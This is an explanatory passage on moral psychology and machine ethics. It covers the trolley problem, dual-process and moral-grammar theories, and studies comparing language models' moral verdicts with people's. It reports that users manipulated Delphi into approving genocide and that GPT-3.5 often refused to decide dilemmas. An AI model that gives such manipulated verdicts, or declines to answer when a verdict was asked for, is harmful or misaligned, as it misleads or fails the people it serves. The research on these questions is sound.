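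The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a related view that avoids this objection. He argued that we assess basic moral principles with the same general capacity we use to assess logic. Our ancestors benefited from reasoning well, so natural selection would have favoured a reliable capacity. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane reply that a capacity that is reliable about logic need not be reliable about ethics, and that people with emotional deficits make unusual moral judgements even when much of their ability to reason is intact. They conclude that people are very unlikely to form moral judgements through general rational capacities alone.

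Singer has a point about impartiality. Natural selection explains concern for relatives and allies much better than it explains the belief that every stranger matters equally, so that belief is harder to debunk than an aversion to pushing. But natural selection does not obviously favour respect for strangers' rights either. A deontologist could say that reason extended this respect from a few people to everyone, as Singer says it extended concern for welfare.

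### Emotion, rules and rationalisation

The comparison with Alice works because height has nothing to do with wit or kindness, but emotion and moral judgement may not be unrelated in this way. If people become upset *because* they recognise that an act violates someone's rights, a theory of rights should match their emotions, and there is no coincidence to explain. In a comment printed with Greene's chapter, Mikhail wrote that Greene's studies suggest only that some perceived deontological violations are associated with strong emotions, which few people would deny.

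The studies of patients and drugs give Greene a partial answer, because they suggest that emotion affects verdicts and does not only follow them. But this does not show that emotion makes verdicts worse. Emotion may draw a person's attention to something important, such as what the man on the bridge is about to go through. If removing emotion improved judgement, patients with vmPFC damage should be unusually good judges. Berker points out that many of them make decisions in their own lives that are disastrous by almost any standard. He finds it awkward to use these patients as evidence for the dual-process theory and then recommend, in effect, that the rest of us become more like them.

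The philosopher Emilian Mihailov argues that the evidence does not show that deontology is confabulation, because the alarm-like emotions Greene describes are resistant to it. Comparing the footbridge case with the experiment on tights shows some of the difference. The people who chose a pair of tights had no idea that its position had influenced them. Someone who refuses to push the man usually knows that the idea horrifies him, though he may be unable to explain why.

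Kant himself is an awkward example for Greene. He held that it would be wrong to lie to a would-be murderer to protect a friend hiding in one's house. Here Kant followed his theory against a strong intuition, so he can hardly have been rationalising that intuition. Greene replies that this is an exception and that it embarrasses modern Kantians. He advises anyone who wants to predict which of Kant's conclusions they will reject to "follow the emotions". This may well predict correctly, but it does not show that Kantians are rationalising, because philosophers who treat intuitions as evidence would also revise a theory that gave an appalling answer.

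### Intuitions as a competence or as learning

Psychology can also be used to defend moral intuitions. If Mikhail is right, the footbridge verdict comes from a system that takes account of causes, intentions and consent, all of which matter to courts and to most moral theories. Calling it a gut reaction would then be misleading. Mikhail and the legal scholar Matthias Mahlmann connect this idea with a recurring view in philosophy that humans have a special cognitive capacity for recognising a just social order.

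Montemayor, in *Moral Innatism and Legal Theory*, asks whether an innate moral capacity should be the basis of a theory of moral and legal obligations, even if experiments prove that it exists. The comparison with grammar makes such a basis look more promising than it is. If all native speakers of a language accept a sentence, and not through a performance error, the sentence is grammatical in that language, and they cannot be wrong about it. But slavery would be wrong even if everyone in a society accepted it.

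A complete description of people's moral competence would therefore show what they are disposed to judge but not whether they judge correctly. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane observe that an innate origin does not show that a judgement is correct either, because natural selection favours dispositions that help organisms to reproduce, whether or not those dispositions lead to accurate moral judgements. Greene and the moral grammarians both trace moral intuitions to evolution. Greene takes this as a reason for suspicion, while some moral grammarians write as if uncovering the innate code were the aim of moral philosophy.

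The philosopher Peter Railton defends moral intuitions by appealing to learning. People constantly receive feedback about what others intend and how actions turn out, and their brains adjust to it. An intuition formed this way may reflect a lot of evidence that the person cannot put into words, just as an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. On this view, an intuition can be automatic and emotional and still respond to reasons.

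Railton suggests that deontological intuitions may come from learning which kinds of behaviour go with callous or antisocial characters. In support, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite a 2016 study by Jim Everett and colleagues on how people assess others' trustworthiness from their moral judgements. A person who would readily throw someone off a bridge is usually dangerous, and it is reasonable to be alarmed by him.

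This gives the intuition a better origin than an evolutionary accident, but it may not justify the footbridge verdict. In the story, the bystander wants only to save five lives, and the push will work. If people object because such acts usually reveal a bad character, their intuition is well founded in ordinary life but may mislead them here. Greene could accept most of this, since he also holds that automatic responses work well in the conditions that shaped them.

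Demaree-Cotton and Kahane raise the deeper problem that learning can be rational, in the sense that it identifies patterns and relates them to a person's existing goals, without discovering whether those goals are good. They find it hard to see how someone could learn that an act was wrong in itself, apart from its usual effects or the character it reveals, so a defence of deontological intuitions based on learning may end up justifying them on broadly consequentialist grounds. And if children infer that acts are worse than omissions merely from what adults happen to tell them off for, as Nichols and colleagues propose, that origin may discredit the belief as much as an evolutionary one would.

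### Reflective equilibrium

If intuitions have some value but can be questioned, people need a way to decide which to keep. Rawls proposed *reflective equilibrium*, a method of adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit together.

Suppose someone starts with the principle that one should always save the greater number and the judgements that the bystander may throw the switch but may not push the man. The principle conflicts with her judgement about the push, so she adds an exception for using a person as a means. The amended principle fits both cases, but it also forbids turning the trolley in the loop case, which seems permissible to her. She can give up that judgement or amend the principle again. Neither principles nor judgements always take priority, and she stops when they fit together and she sees no reason to change either.

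In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she considers only her own judgements and the principles that fit them. The result may be little more than an account of what she already believed, like a grammarian's description of her moral competence. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival moral theories and anything else relevant, including psychology. If she discovers that the use of muscular force influences her verdict on the footbridge case, and she cannot see why it should matter, she has a reason to give the verdict less weight.

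Singer argues that the unreliability of deontological intuitions shows the whole method of reflective equilibrium to be misguided. Greene makes a similar complaint about deontologists' reliance on intuitions, which he describes as "garbage in, garbage out". Coherence alone does not protect against bad intuitions, since someone with thoroughly racist intuitions could bring his principles into line with them. People who start from different judgements may also reach different equilibria. But the philosopher Folke Tersman replied to Singer that wide reflective equilibrium can take evidence of unreliability into account. Berker thinks Tersman concedes too readily that the brain research might provide such evidence, but this does not affect Tersman's point about the method.

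Singer's own argument also depends on a judgement of the kind the method uses. Psychologists can tell him that people respond differently to harms that are up close and personal. To conclude that this response is a mistake, he has to judge that the difference is morally irrelevant, and he defends that judgement by asking readers whether they can see how it could matter.

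## Machines built on models of human moral judgement

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that take moral considerations into account. Some researchers have tried to build such machines from theories like Mikhail's and Greene's, while others have trained them on people's verdicts. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now answer trolley cases without special preparation. Researchers have begun to give them the same dilemmas they give people.

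### Double effect as a computer program

Mikhail's rules suit programmers because he states them formally. In 2007, the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote logic programs that applied the doctrine of double effect to several trolley cases. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Their programs worked out the consequences of each possible act, ruled out intentional killing, and selected the best remaining act.

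To use a simplified program of this kind on the switch case, the programmer enters three facts. Throwing the switch turns the trolley, the turned trolley hits the workman, and the trolley hits the five if nothing turns or stops it. The program then takes four steps:

1. It lists the options, which are to throw the switch or do nothing.
2. It follows the facts forward and finds one death if the bystander throws the switch and five if he does not.
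3. It deletes the collision with the workman from the chain of events and checks whether the five still survive. They do, so the collision is a side effect and the option stays on the list.
4. It compares the remaining options and chooses to throw the switch, because fewer people die.

In the footbridge case, deleting the collision at step 3 lets the trolley run on into the five. The collision is therefore a means, and the program rejects the push. It also rejects turning the trolley in the loop case, although about half of the participants in Mikhail's studies approved of that. (Step 3 is close to Thomson's test of whether the agent could have saved the five if the one had vanished. Pereira and Saptawijaya used counterfactual questions of this sort in later work.)

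The verdict depends heavily on how the programmer describes the harm. If the facts for the footbridge case list the man's death as the harm instead of the collision, step 3 deletes only the death. The collision still stops the trolley, so the program classes the death as a side effect and the push as permissible. Mikhail avoids this result because his rule is about battery, but he also claims that the mind works out which events are batteries, whereas the program needs the programmer to specify the harm. Martin Mose Bentzen's 2016 version of the doctrine for social robots has the same limitation, since someone has to specify what the robot's actions cause and what it intends.

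### Moral systems and ranked norms

DeBellis (2018), in *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology*, used the comparison with grammar for a broader program. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for kinds of things and the relations between them. DeBellis entered more than 40 moral choices from philosophy, psychology, anthropology and biology. He also wrote rules for whole moral systems, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule and Kant's categorical imperative, but he did not list double effect among them.

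In one of his examples, someone can jiggle the tracks so that a trolley hits one hiker instead of five. His utilitarian rule picks the option with the higher average well-being, and his fairness rule picks the one where well-being varies less, measured by standard deviation. Well-being could be scored as 1 for each hiker who lives and 0 for each who dies.

| Outcome | Average well-being | Standard deviation |
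|---|---|---|
| One hiker dies | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Five hikers die | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the program jiggles the tracks, and it would also push the man off the footbridge because the numbers are the same. The fairness rule does not distinguish between the two outcomes, and it would rank a third option that killed all six hikers above both, because everyone's well-being would then be equal. The utilitarian rule also gives no answer if the programmer averages over survivors only, since their average well-being is 1 either way. DeBellis's rules illustrate his argument that formal models expose confusions that informal statements hide.

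*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies hand-written norms to agents that learn by trial and error. The benchmark has 98 trolley-style problems in which a simulated agent moves around a grid, pulls levers and pushes people. The agent gains points for reaching a goal and loses points for taking time or getting hurt, so harm to anyone on the tracks does not affect its basic reward. The designer separately ranks a set of moral norms, and the benchmark scores the agent's behaviour against that ranking.

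In one problem, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. There are two norms, to avoid personal harm and to minimise harm. The norm that ranks first gets a weight of 200 and the other a weight of 1:

score = (200 × score on the first norm + score on the second norm) / 201

An agent scores 1 for avoiding personal harm if it does not push and 0 if it does. Its score for minimising harm is 1, less 0.2 for each death.

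| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Because the weight is large, no reduction in deaths can make up for a push, and under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores almost as well as one that saves two of them. Rosen and colleagues found that standard methods for training safe agents had important limitations on these problems. Even a perfect score would show only that an agent followed its designer's ranking of the norms, which may differ from most people's.

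### Machines with two processes

In 2010, Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen described how an architecture called LIDA might make moral decisions. LIDA works in rapid cycles in which pieces of information compete for attention, the winner becomes available to the whole system, and the system selects an action. Familiar situations can trigger a learned response that carries a feeling. In harder cases, one process proposes an action and others object to it or support it. If no objection comes before a timer runs out, LIDA acts on the proposal.

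On the footbridge, LIDA might generate a proposal to push the man, then an objection based on a learned aversion to shoving people, then support for the proposal because it would save five people and kill one. This resembles Greene's conflict between two processes, but LIDA does not tie feelings to deontological answers or deliberation to utilitarian ones. The paper presented a design for a moral agent and reported no verdicts to compare with people's.

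In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) gives three reasons why dual-process theory suits artificial agents better than Haidt's social intuitionist model: the theory connects moral thinking to established ethical theories, has experimental support, and focuses on reasoning without relying on intuition. The last reason fits only half of the theory, since Greene attributes deontological answers to automatic responses. The first reason is also weaker than it looks, because "utilitarian" and "deontological" are only labels for people's answers.

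Passamonti takes from Greene's work with Joseph Paxton the idea that moral reasoning involves checking a new judgement for consistency with earlier commitments. His machine would therefore check whether an act has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether that judgement fits every commitment the machine already has. He argues that nobody could guarantee that such a machine would always reach a decision, because Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He concludes that machines which infer their principles from data cannot be moral agents.

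Turing's result is about all possible programs, though, and a designer can often guarantee that a particular program will stop. A machine that checks a finite list of commitments and has a time limit will always finish, and LIDA's timer has much the same effect. The decision may be bad, but people also decide badly under time pressure, and some never reach a decision.

### Learning from people's verdicts

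Another approach is to collect many human judgements and find a pattern in them. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The website collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied the number of people at risk and their age, sex and social status, among other things. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, as was the preference for humans over pets in the Southern one.

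In the same year, Richard Kim and colleagues used such choices to infer how much weight a person gives to each feature. Their model adds up the weights on each side and converts the difference into a probability. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to each extra life and 1.5 to youth, and the car can save either two elderly people or one child. The elderly pair gain 1 for the extra life and the child gains 1.5 for youth, so the child leads by 0.5. The probability of saving the child is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. When a person has answered only a few questions, the model relies more on the weights typical of that person's group.

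These weights are easy to inspect, but they cover only the features in the data. Every Moral Machine scenario is a choice between two groups, and none involves using a person's body to stop the car, so the data cannot show whether people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) dropped the fixed list of features and trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. A user types a short description and Delphi returns a verdict. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

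Delphi predicted the correct judgement for 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2020. The new examples came from the same collection as the training data, so the score measures how well Delphi predicted the opinions of people like those who supplied that data. Jiang and colleagues compared the method to Rawls's early proposal to look for patterns in many people's moral opinions. They accepted that a complete system would also need principles that could overrule common opinion.

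Delphi's developers also acknowledged that it had pervasive biases and inconsistencies. The public sent it more than four million queries, and users got it to approve of genocide if the genocide would make everybody happy. It had presumably learned that happiness usually counts in favour of an act, but not that some acts are too terrible for this to matter. Other researchers have since used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games towards social norms and to detect unsafe dialogue. Most later work, however, tests general-purpose language models directly.

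### Prompts taken from moral psychology

Unlike the logic programs, a language model can read a story, and it can be prompted to look for particular things in it. In 2022, Zhijing Jin and colleagues collected cases in which people might accept breaking a rule, such as jumping a queue for a good reason. For each case, they asked a language model in turn whether the act broke a rule, what the rule was for, who would be better or worse off, and whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Prompted this way, the model predicted people's verdicts better than the seven other language models they tested, by 6.2 points on a standard accuracy measure.

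The improvement does not show that the model reached its verdicts by following the steps. The principles a language model states in its written reasoning may, like those a person states, differ from the ones that guide its judgements.

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, built a dataset for testing the stages separately. People who spoke one of six languages read a dilemma, chose an action, and rated how much emotions, relationships, laws and other factors had influenced them. Researchers can then ask a model to predict both the choice and the factors. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, wrote many of the scenarios and options, so they may be less varied, or easier for similar models to predict, than the dilemmas people meet in life.

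Sydney Levine, who had earlier worked with Mikhail on linguistic probes, proposed *resource-rational contractualism* with her colleagues in 2025. Contractualism judges an act by whether the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. Working this out in full takes a lot of time and information, so Levine and her colleagues suggest that AI systems should approximate the agreement with quicker methods, spending more effort where accuracy matters more. A system might follow an ordinary rule in a routine case and simulate a negotiation in an unusual one. These two methods resemble Greene's automatic and manual modes, except that both aim at the same standard. Nobody can test the proposal properly until somebody specifies which shortcuts a system should use and when.

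### How closely language models agree with people

Two studies from 2024 applied the Moral Machine experiment to language models. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 (all 2023). Like people, the models broadly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be more extreme. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared models' preferences with those of people who speak different languages. Of the models tested, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) agreed most with people and GPT-4o mini (2024) agreed least.

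A model can reach the same moral verdicts as people for different reasons. *MoCa* (2023) pointed out that earlier tests had varied only a few features of the trolley cases, although psychologists had found many more that affect people's judgements. It found that newer models agreed more closely with people overall but still weighed these features quite differently from the way people do.

Small changes in format can also create or remove apparent agreement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld.

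In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested how wording affects advice about realistic dilemmas. The first study in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3 and Claude 3 (both 2024) with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger *omission bias*, favouring doing nothing more often than people did.

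A second study with 490 participants found the same bias, and also found that all the models except GPT-4o (2024) tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. Such a model could contradict itself by answering "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people did not share this tendency to say "no".

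### Legal dilemmas and the footbridge

*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, a 2025 model that works through a problem before answering, on 41 trolley cases and similar dilemmas. On average, the models chose to intervene 64% of the time and people 52%, which is almost the opposite of an omission bias. When asked to predict people's choices, the models underestimated how often people would give deontological answers.

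The researchers wanted to know whether a legislator could correct this with instructions. One instruction treated human dignity as absolute, another said to balance dignity against the number of lives, and a third said to save as many lives as possible. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose to intervene. (The GPT-3.5 figures follow from the averages for all three models combined.)

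| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives | 11% | 89% | 73% |
| Save the most lives | 82% | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 hardly responded to the instruction about absolute dignity. GPT-3.5 seemed to follow it, but in 69% of cases it had refused to decide, and Engel and colleagues counted refusals as not intervening. In the footbridge case, GPT-3.5 gave no decision three times out of four even without an instruction. Counting refusals this way can make a model appear to share people's reluctance to push when it has given no verdict. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes responding to refusals with a further prompt that told ChatGPT and Sonnet to choose one of the options. This produces a verdict, but possibly one the model would not otherwise have given.

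The individual cases fit neither Greene's theory nor Mikhail's. Without instructions, GPT-4 always approved of the surgeon taking a healthy person's organs to save five patients. In the same condition, o3-mini approved of this only 28% of the time, yet it approved of pushing the man off the footbridge unless told that dignity was absolute. Both acts are personal harms that use someone as a means, so neither theory gives a reason to accept one and reject the other. The models' training text probably also included these famous cases and philosophers' discussions of them.

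Cheung and colleagues found too much inaction and Engel and colleagues too much intervention, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Both studies included GPT-4, so differences between models do not fully explain it. Cheung and colleagues asked for advice on realistic dilemmas, which may make a model more cautious than trolley problems do. Some of the human responses in Engel and colleagues' study also came from visitors to a website of humorous trolley problems, who may have been more willing than most people to sacrifice someone.

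The version published in 2026 adds four models. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) quotes its abstract, which reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) came closest to people. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) responded most to instructions, while Llama 4 Scout (2025) and Mistral Nemo (2024) responded little to them and had a strong utilitarian bias. These differences make it risky to generalise from one company's models to another's, or from these models to those released later in 2026.

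### Choosing who gets a kidney

Trolley cases are unlike most decisions that anyone would hand to a machine. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in June 2026) uses a more practical problem, in which the respondent has to choose between two patients who need the same kidney. It compares people's answers from earlier studies with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

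When one patient was better off in every respect that mattered, the models' choices nearly always matched people's, but they diverged when the considerations conflicted. People generally gave priority to the younger patient, but might choose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Each of these models behaved as if one consideration had absolute priority, as the top norm does in MoralityGym.

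The models' answers were also more uniform than people's. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went to the less popular patient. When the researchers put the questions to each model 60 times, the less popular choice made up between 0.2% and 6% of its answers. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, although people often did. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a university news article about the study, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may flip a coin because they do not want to accept agency. If so, a model's decisiveness does not mean that it found the choice easier, because it may lack that motive.

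Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open-source models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on those people's next ten. The best, Qwen 3 14B (2025), predicted 58% of the decisions correctly before training and 77% after. A decision tree, a simple statistical method trained only on these data, reached 78%. The language model had apparently learned the main patterns in people's choices but little beyond them.

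Training also made the models flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people answer the same question differently. Giving a model a description of the person does not necessarily solve this. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, asked models to answer as people of different backgrounds, and the models' critical decisions shifted more than those of real people. Political identity had the largest influence.

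Researchers usually treat people's answers as a fixed standard, but people may change their minds after consulting a model. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often could not tell a language model's moral justifications from a person's, though they agreed more with those they believed a person had written. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants interacted with a version of GPT-4o that gave either deontological or utilitarian responses, and the researchers used process dissociation on 20 dilemmas to measure changes in participants' own inclinations of both kinds. If people's judgements do shift towards those of the systems they consult, the two could agree more without the systems having learned anything more about human judgement.

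## Should machine ethics follow human moral intuitions?

Most of the language model studies described above score a model by how closely it agrees with people. Some machine ethicists think this agreement is the right goal. Others object that it would build human mistakes into machines. A third group would use people's intuitions as evidence but correct those that do not stand up to criticism.

### The case for matching people

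A self-driving car shares the road with people who never accepted its designers' moral theory but have to live with its decisions and need to predict them. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb expects a car to behave roughly as a decent driver would, so a car that followed an unfamiliar theory could be dangerous even if the theory were true.

Designers also have no theory they can safely rely on. Philosophers have argued about the trolley problem for more than fifty years without agreeing on a principle. A company that made its cars utilitarian would impose a view that many thoughtful people reject, and if the view were mistaken, every car would repeat the mistake. Copying people's judgements spares the company from choosing a theory and preserves distinctions that people draw but nobody has managed to write down.

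Some of the Moral Machine's creators moved towards this position. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) reports Edmond Awad as saying that the experiment was originally meant to be purely descriptive, showing what people prefer. But Awad and two of his co-authors also helped to write a paper that proposed a "voting-based system for ethical decision making". The system would use the data to automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions, even without established principles for judging which decisions are right.

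One difficulty is that people's moral judgements can conflict with their own preferences. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people approved of self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. They wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy both their moral judgements and their preferences as passengers.

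People also disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models' judgements matched people's when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models did not reproduce the range of opinion and their answers reflected a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced this gap. Reproducing the range of opinion may be enough for a system that gives advice, since it can describe several views. But a self-driving car must choose one action, and if 55% of people would swerve and 45% would not, nearly half will think it chose wrongly even if it follows the majority.

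*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) presents different views on how machines should handle cases where people disagree about the ethics. Susan and Michael Anderson would sometimes leave the decision to a human. Ben Byford points out that there may be no time for this in a car or a stock market. Adam Poulsen would let machines make moral decisions only within preset limits, so that a care robot, for example, could adapt to each patient's values. His proposal suits care robots better than cars, because a car's passenger and the pedestrian in front of it may want opposite things.

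### The case against

The basic objection to matching human intuitions is that a survey shows what people judge to be right, not what is right. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, citing evidence from moral psychology and neuroeconomics. They thought machine ethics should look to what people would want under ideal conditions, such as with better information, and not simply to what they want now.

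Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a related criticism of Delphi, the model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. The judgements describe what certain people thought, but output stating that an act "is wrong" looks like a moral verdict to users. Averaging opinions does not give the result moral authority. Talat and colleagues wanted machine ethics research to focus on transparency, democratic values and accountability instead.

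Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting people's moral judgements with predicting their answers to arithmetic questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would also reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The comparison is good, but it leaves out the main difficulty, which is that there is no agreed way to check a moral verdict as a teacher checks a sum. A designer may therefore know that people are sometimes wrong without knowing when.

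A system that combines people's opinions can also contradict itself even if every one of those people is consistent. Suppose three people consider the loop case, where the trolley will stop only if it hits the workman:

| | Is it always wrong to use a person as a means? | Does turning the trolley use the workman as a means? | Is turning the trolley wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
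| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept a moral principle and a description of a trolley case that together imply turning the trolley is wrong, yet still judge that turning it is not wrong. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It makes the instruction to "do what people think" ambiguous, because a machine that copied the majority's verdicts would turn the trolley, while one that reasoned from the majority's principles would not.

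### Dilemmas as benchmarks

LaCroix objects more specifically to how machine ethics researchers use philosophers' dilemmas. A benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. When researchers use the Moral Machine as a benchmark, the data are people's survey answers, and a system scores well if its decisions are close to the average answer. Researchers are therefore using the survey as a proxy for the moral facts, although it measures only opinion.

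He calls this a category mistake, because philosophers invented these cases for another purpose. They vary a story until people's intuitions change and then ask which difference was responsible. They conclude only that if people have these intuitions, this distinction explains them. Foot was writing about abortion, and her tram example was useful partly because people have fewer settled opinions about trams than about abortion.

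LaCroix goes further and says that a moral dilemma by design has no right answer. This seems too strong, since Foot and Thomson both relied on verdicts they considered correct. Some test cases also have answers that hardly anyone disputes. For example, Delphi's output that genocide is acceptable if it would make everybody happy is wrong under almost any moral theory. But LaCroix needs only the weaker claim that a survey majority does not establish the right answer where thoughtful people disagree.

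Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that social acceptability is the closest measurable thing to ethics. LaCroix grants this but says that researchers should then call it acceptability, because otherwise a company could advertise a car as ethical for scoring well on trolley problems. He does not object to every use of trolley problems. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), for instance, uses them to compare how many models judge, and such a comparison need not assume that the most human pattern of judgement is the best.

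Dilemmas may also direct attention to the wrong risks. LaCroix gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The car's software had apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. A perfect score on the Moral Machine would not have helped her, because the system never reached a moral choice.

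### Correcting intuitions before using them

Julian Savulescu, Guy Kahane and Christopher Gyngell responded to the Moral Machine in 2019 by arguing that public preferences should inform policy but not determine it. They proposed comparing those preferences with ethical theories and principles, which amounts to a public version of reflective equilibrium.

Suppose a survey finds that people would rather a car spared an executive than a homeless man. A regulator could ask whether anything supports this preference other than the respect people tend to give to wealth. A utilitarian might say that the executive contributes more to society, but that is uncertain, and favouring people on that basis conflicts with the widely held principle that everyone's life has equal worth. The regulator would therefore have good reason to discard the preference. The preference for saving more lives is much easier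 to defend, because many moral theories give some weight to the number of lives saved. The preference for saving the young is harder to assess. A child has more years to lose than a pensioner, but someone who believes that all lives have equal worth may think this should not count.

This approach avoids the worst results of both alternatives, but it is not really a method, because it gives no way to decide how much an intuition should count against a theory that conflicts with it. It also gives power to whoever corrects the intuitions. A regulator could keep the preferences he shares and dismiss the rest as bias. Publishing the reasons for each correction, and asking the public again once they have heard them, would make this harder to do unnoticed.

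### What the rival theories would imply

If Greene is right, muscular force affects people's verdicts on pushing the man, and a machine trained on those verdicts will pick up the same sensitivity and may even exaggerate it. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that people and language models both tended to reject utilitarian sacrifices, but the models were more sensitive to personal framing. A designer who thinks muscular force is morally irrelevant then has a reason to correct the machine.

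It does not follow that the designer should build a utilitarian machine, and even a committed utilitarian might not want to. In a trolley case, the sacrifice is certain to work, but a machine has to estimate whether a sacrifice will work, and it can be wrong.

Suppose a machine faces 10,000 situations, and killing one person would save five in only one of them. The machine detects that situation but also raises 10 false alarms in situations where nobody would otherwise die. If it acts on every alarm, it kills 11 people. If it never sacrifices anyone, five people die. Banning such sacrifices therefore leads to fewer deaths whenever there are more than four false alarms. An aversion to sacrificing one person looks irrational in the footbridge case, where all the facts are given, but it could be a sensible safeguard in a machine that often misjudges the facts.

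If Mikhail is right, designers could in principle give machines the rules that everyone already uses, which should make the machines' verdicts easy to predict. Designers could not find these rules by asking people, who cannot state them. Copying the most common answers would not be reliable either. Just over half of the participants in the 2007 web survey approved of turning the trolley in the loop case, which Mikhail's rules forbid. On his theory, a machine that gave the same verdict might be copying their performance errors.

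If people learn their moral rules, a machine trained on human text may learn rules in a similar way, from similarly selective evidence. Adults object to harmful acts much more often than to failures to prevent harm, so the machine might learn that such failures hardly matter. Some leniency is reasonable for people, since nobody can watch everywhere at once. But a system that monitors every patient on a ward does not have this limit, so a rule that suits a nurse may be too lenient for it. Learned rules also differ between communities, so the rural Mayans who judged harmful omissions as severely as harmful acts might want a stricter machine than people elsewhere.

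None of these recommendations follows from psychology alone:

| Finding, if true | Conclusion about machines | Moral premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Muscular force affects people's verdicts | They should ignore it | Muscular force is morally irrelevant |
| Controlled reasoning produces utilitarian answers | They should maximise welfare | Only welfare matters |
| Everyone shares Mikhail's rules | They should follow those rules | The rules are correct, or machines should respect shared rules even if they are not |
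| Communities learn different rules | They should follow local rules | A community's rules should govern the machines used there |
| People learn to excuse most omissions | They should be stricter about omissions | Whoever can prevent more harm has a greater duty to do so |

Few people would dispute the premise about muscular force, but utilitarians and deontologists disagree about whether only welfare matters. The premise about local rules is hard to defend when a community's rules permit something terrible, even though it sounds tolerant. Without a moral premise, psychology can still establish more practical things, such as how a machine trained on certain verdicts is likely to behave, or whether people will accept it.

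### Different standards for machines

The argument from acceptance depends on people wanting a machine to do what they think a person should do. In a 2015 study that Zhang and colleagues summarise, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed a human considerably more for making the sacrifice than for refraining, but blamed a robot almost as much for refraining as for acting. If a robot copied a cautious human and refrained, people might therefore blame it.

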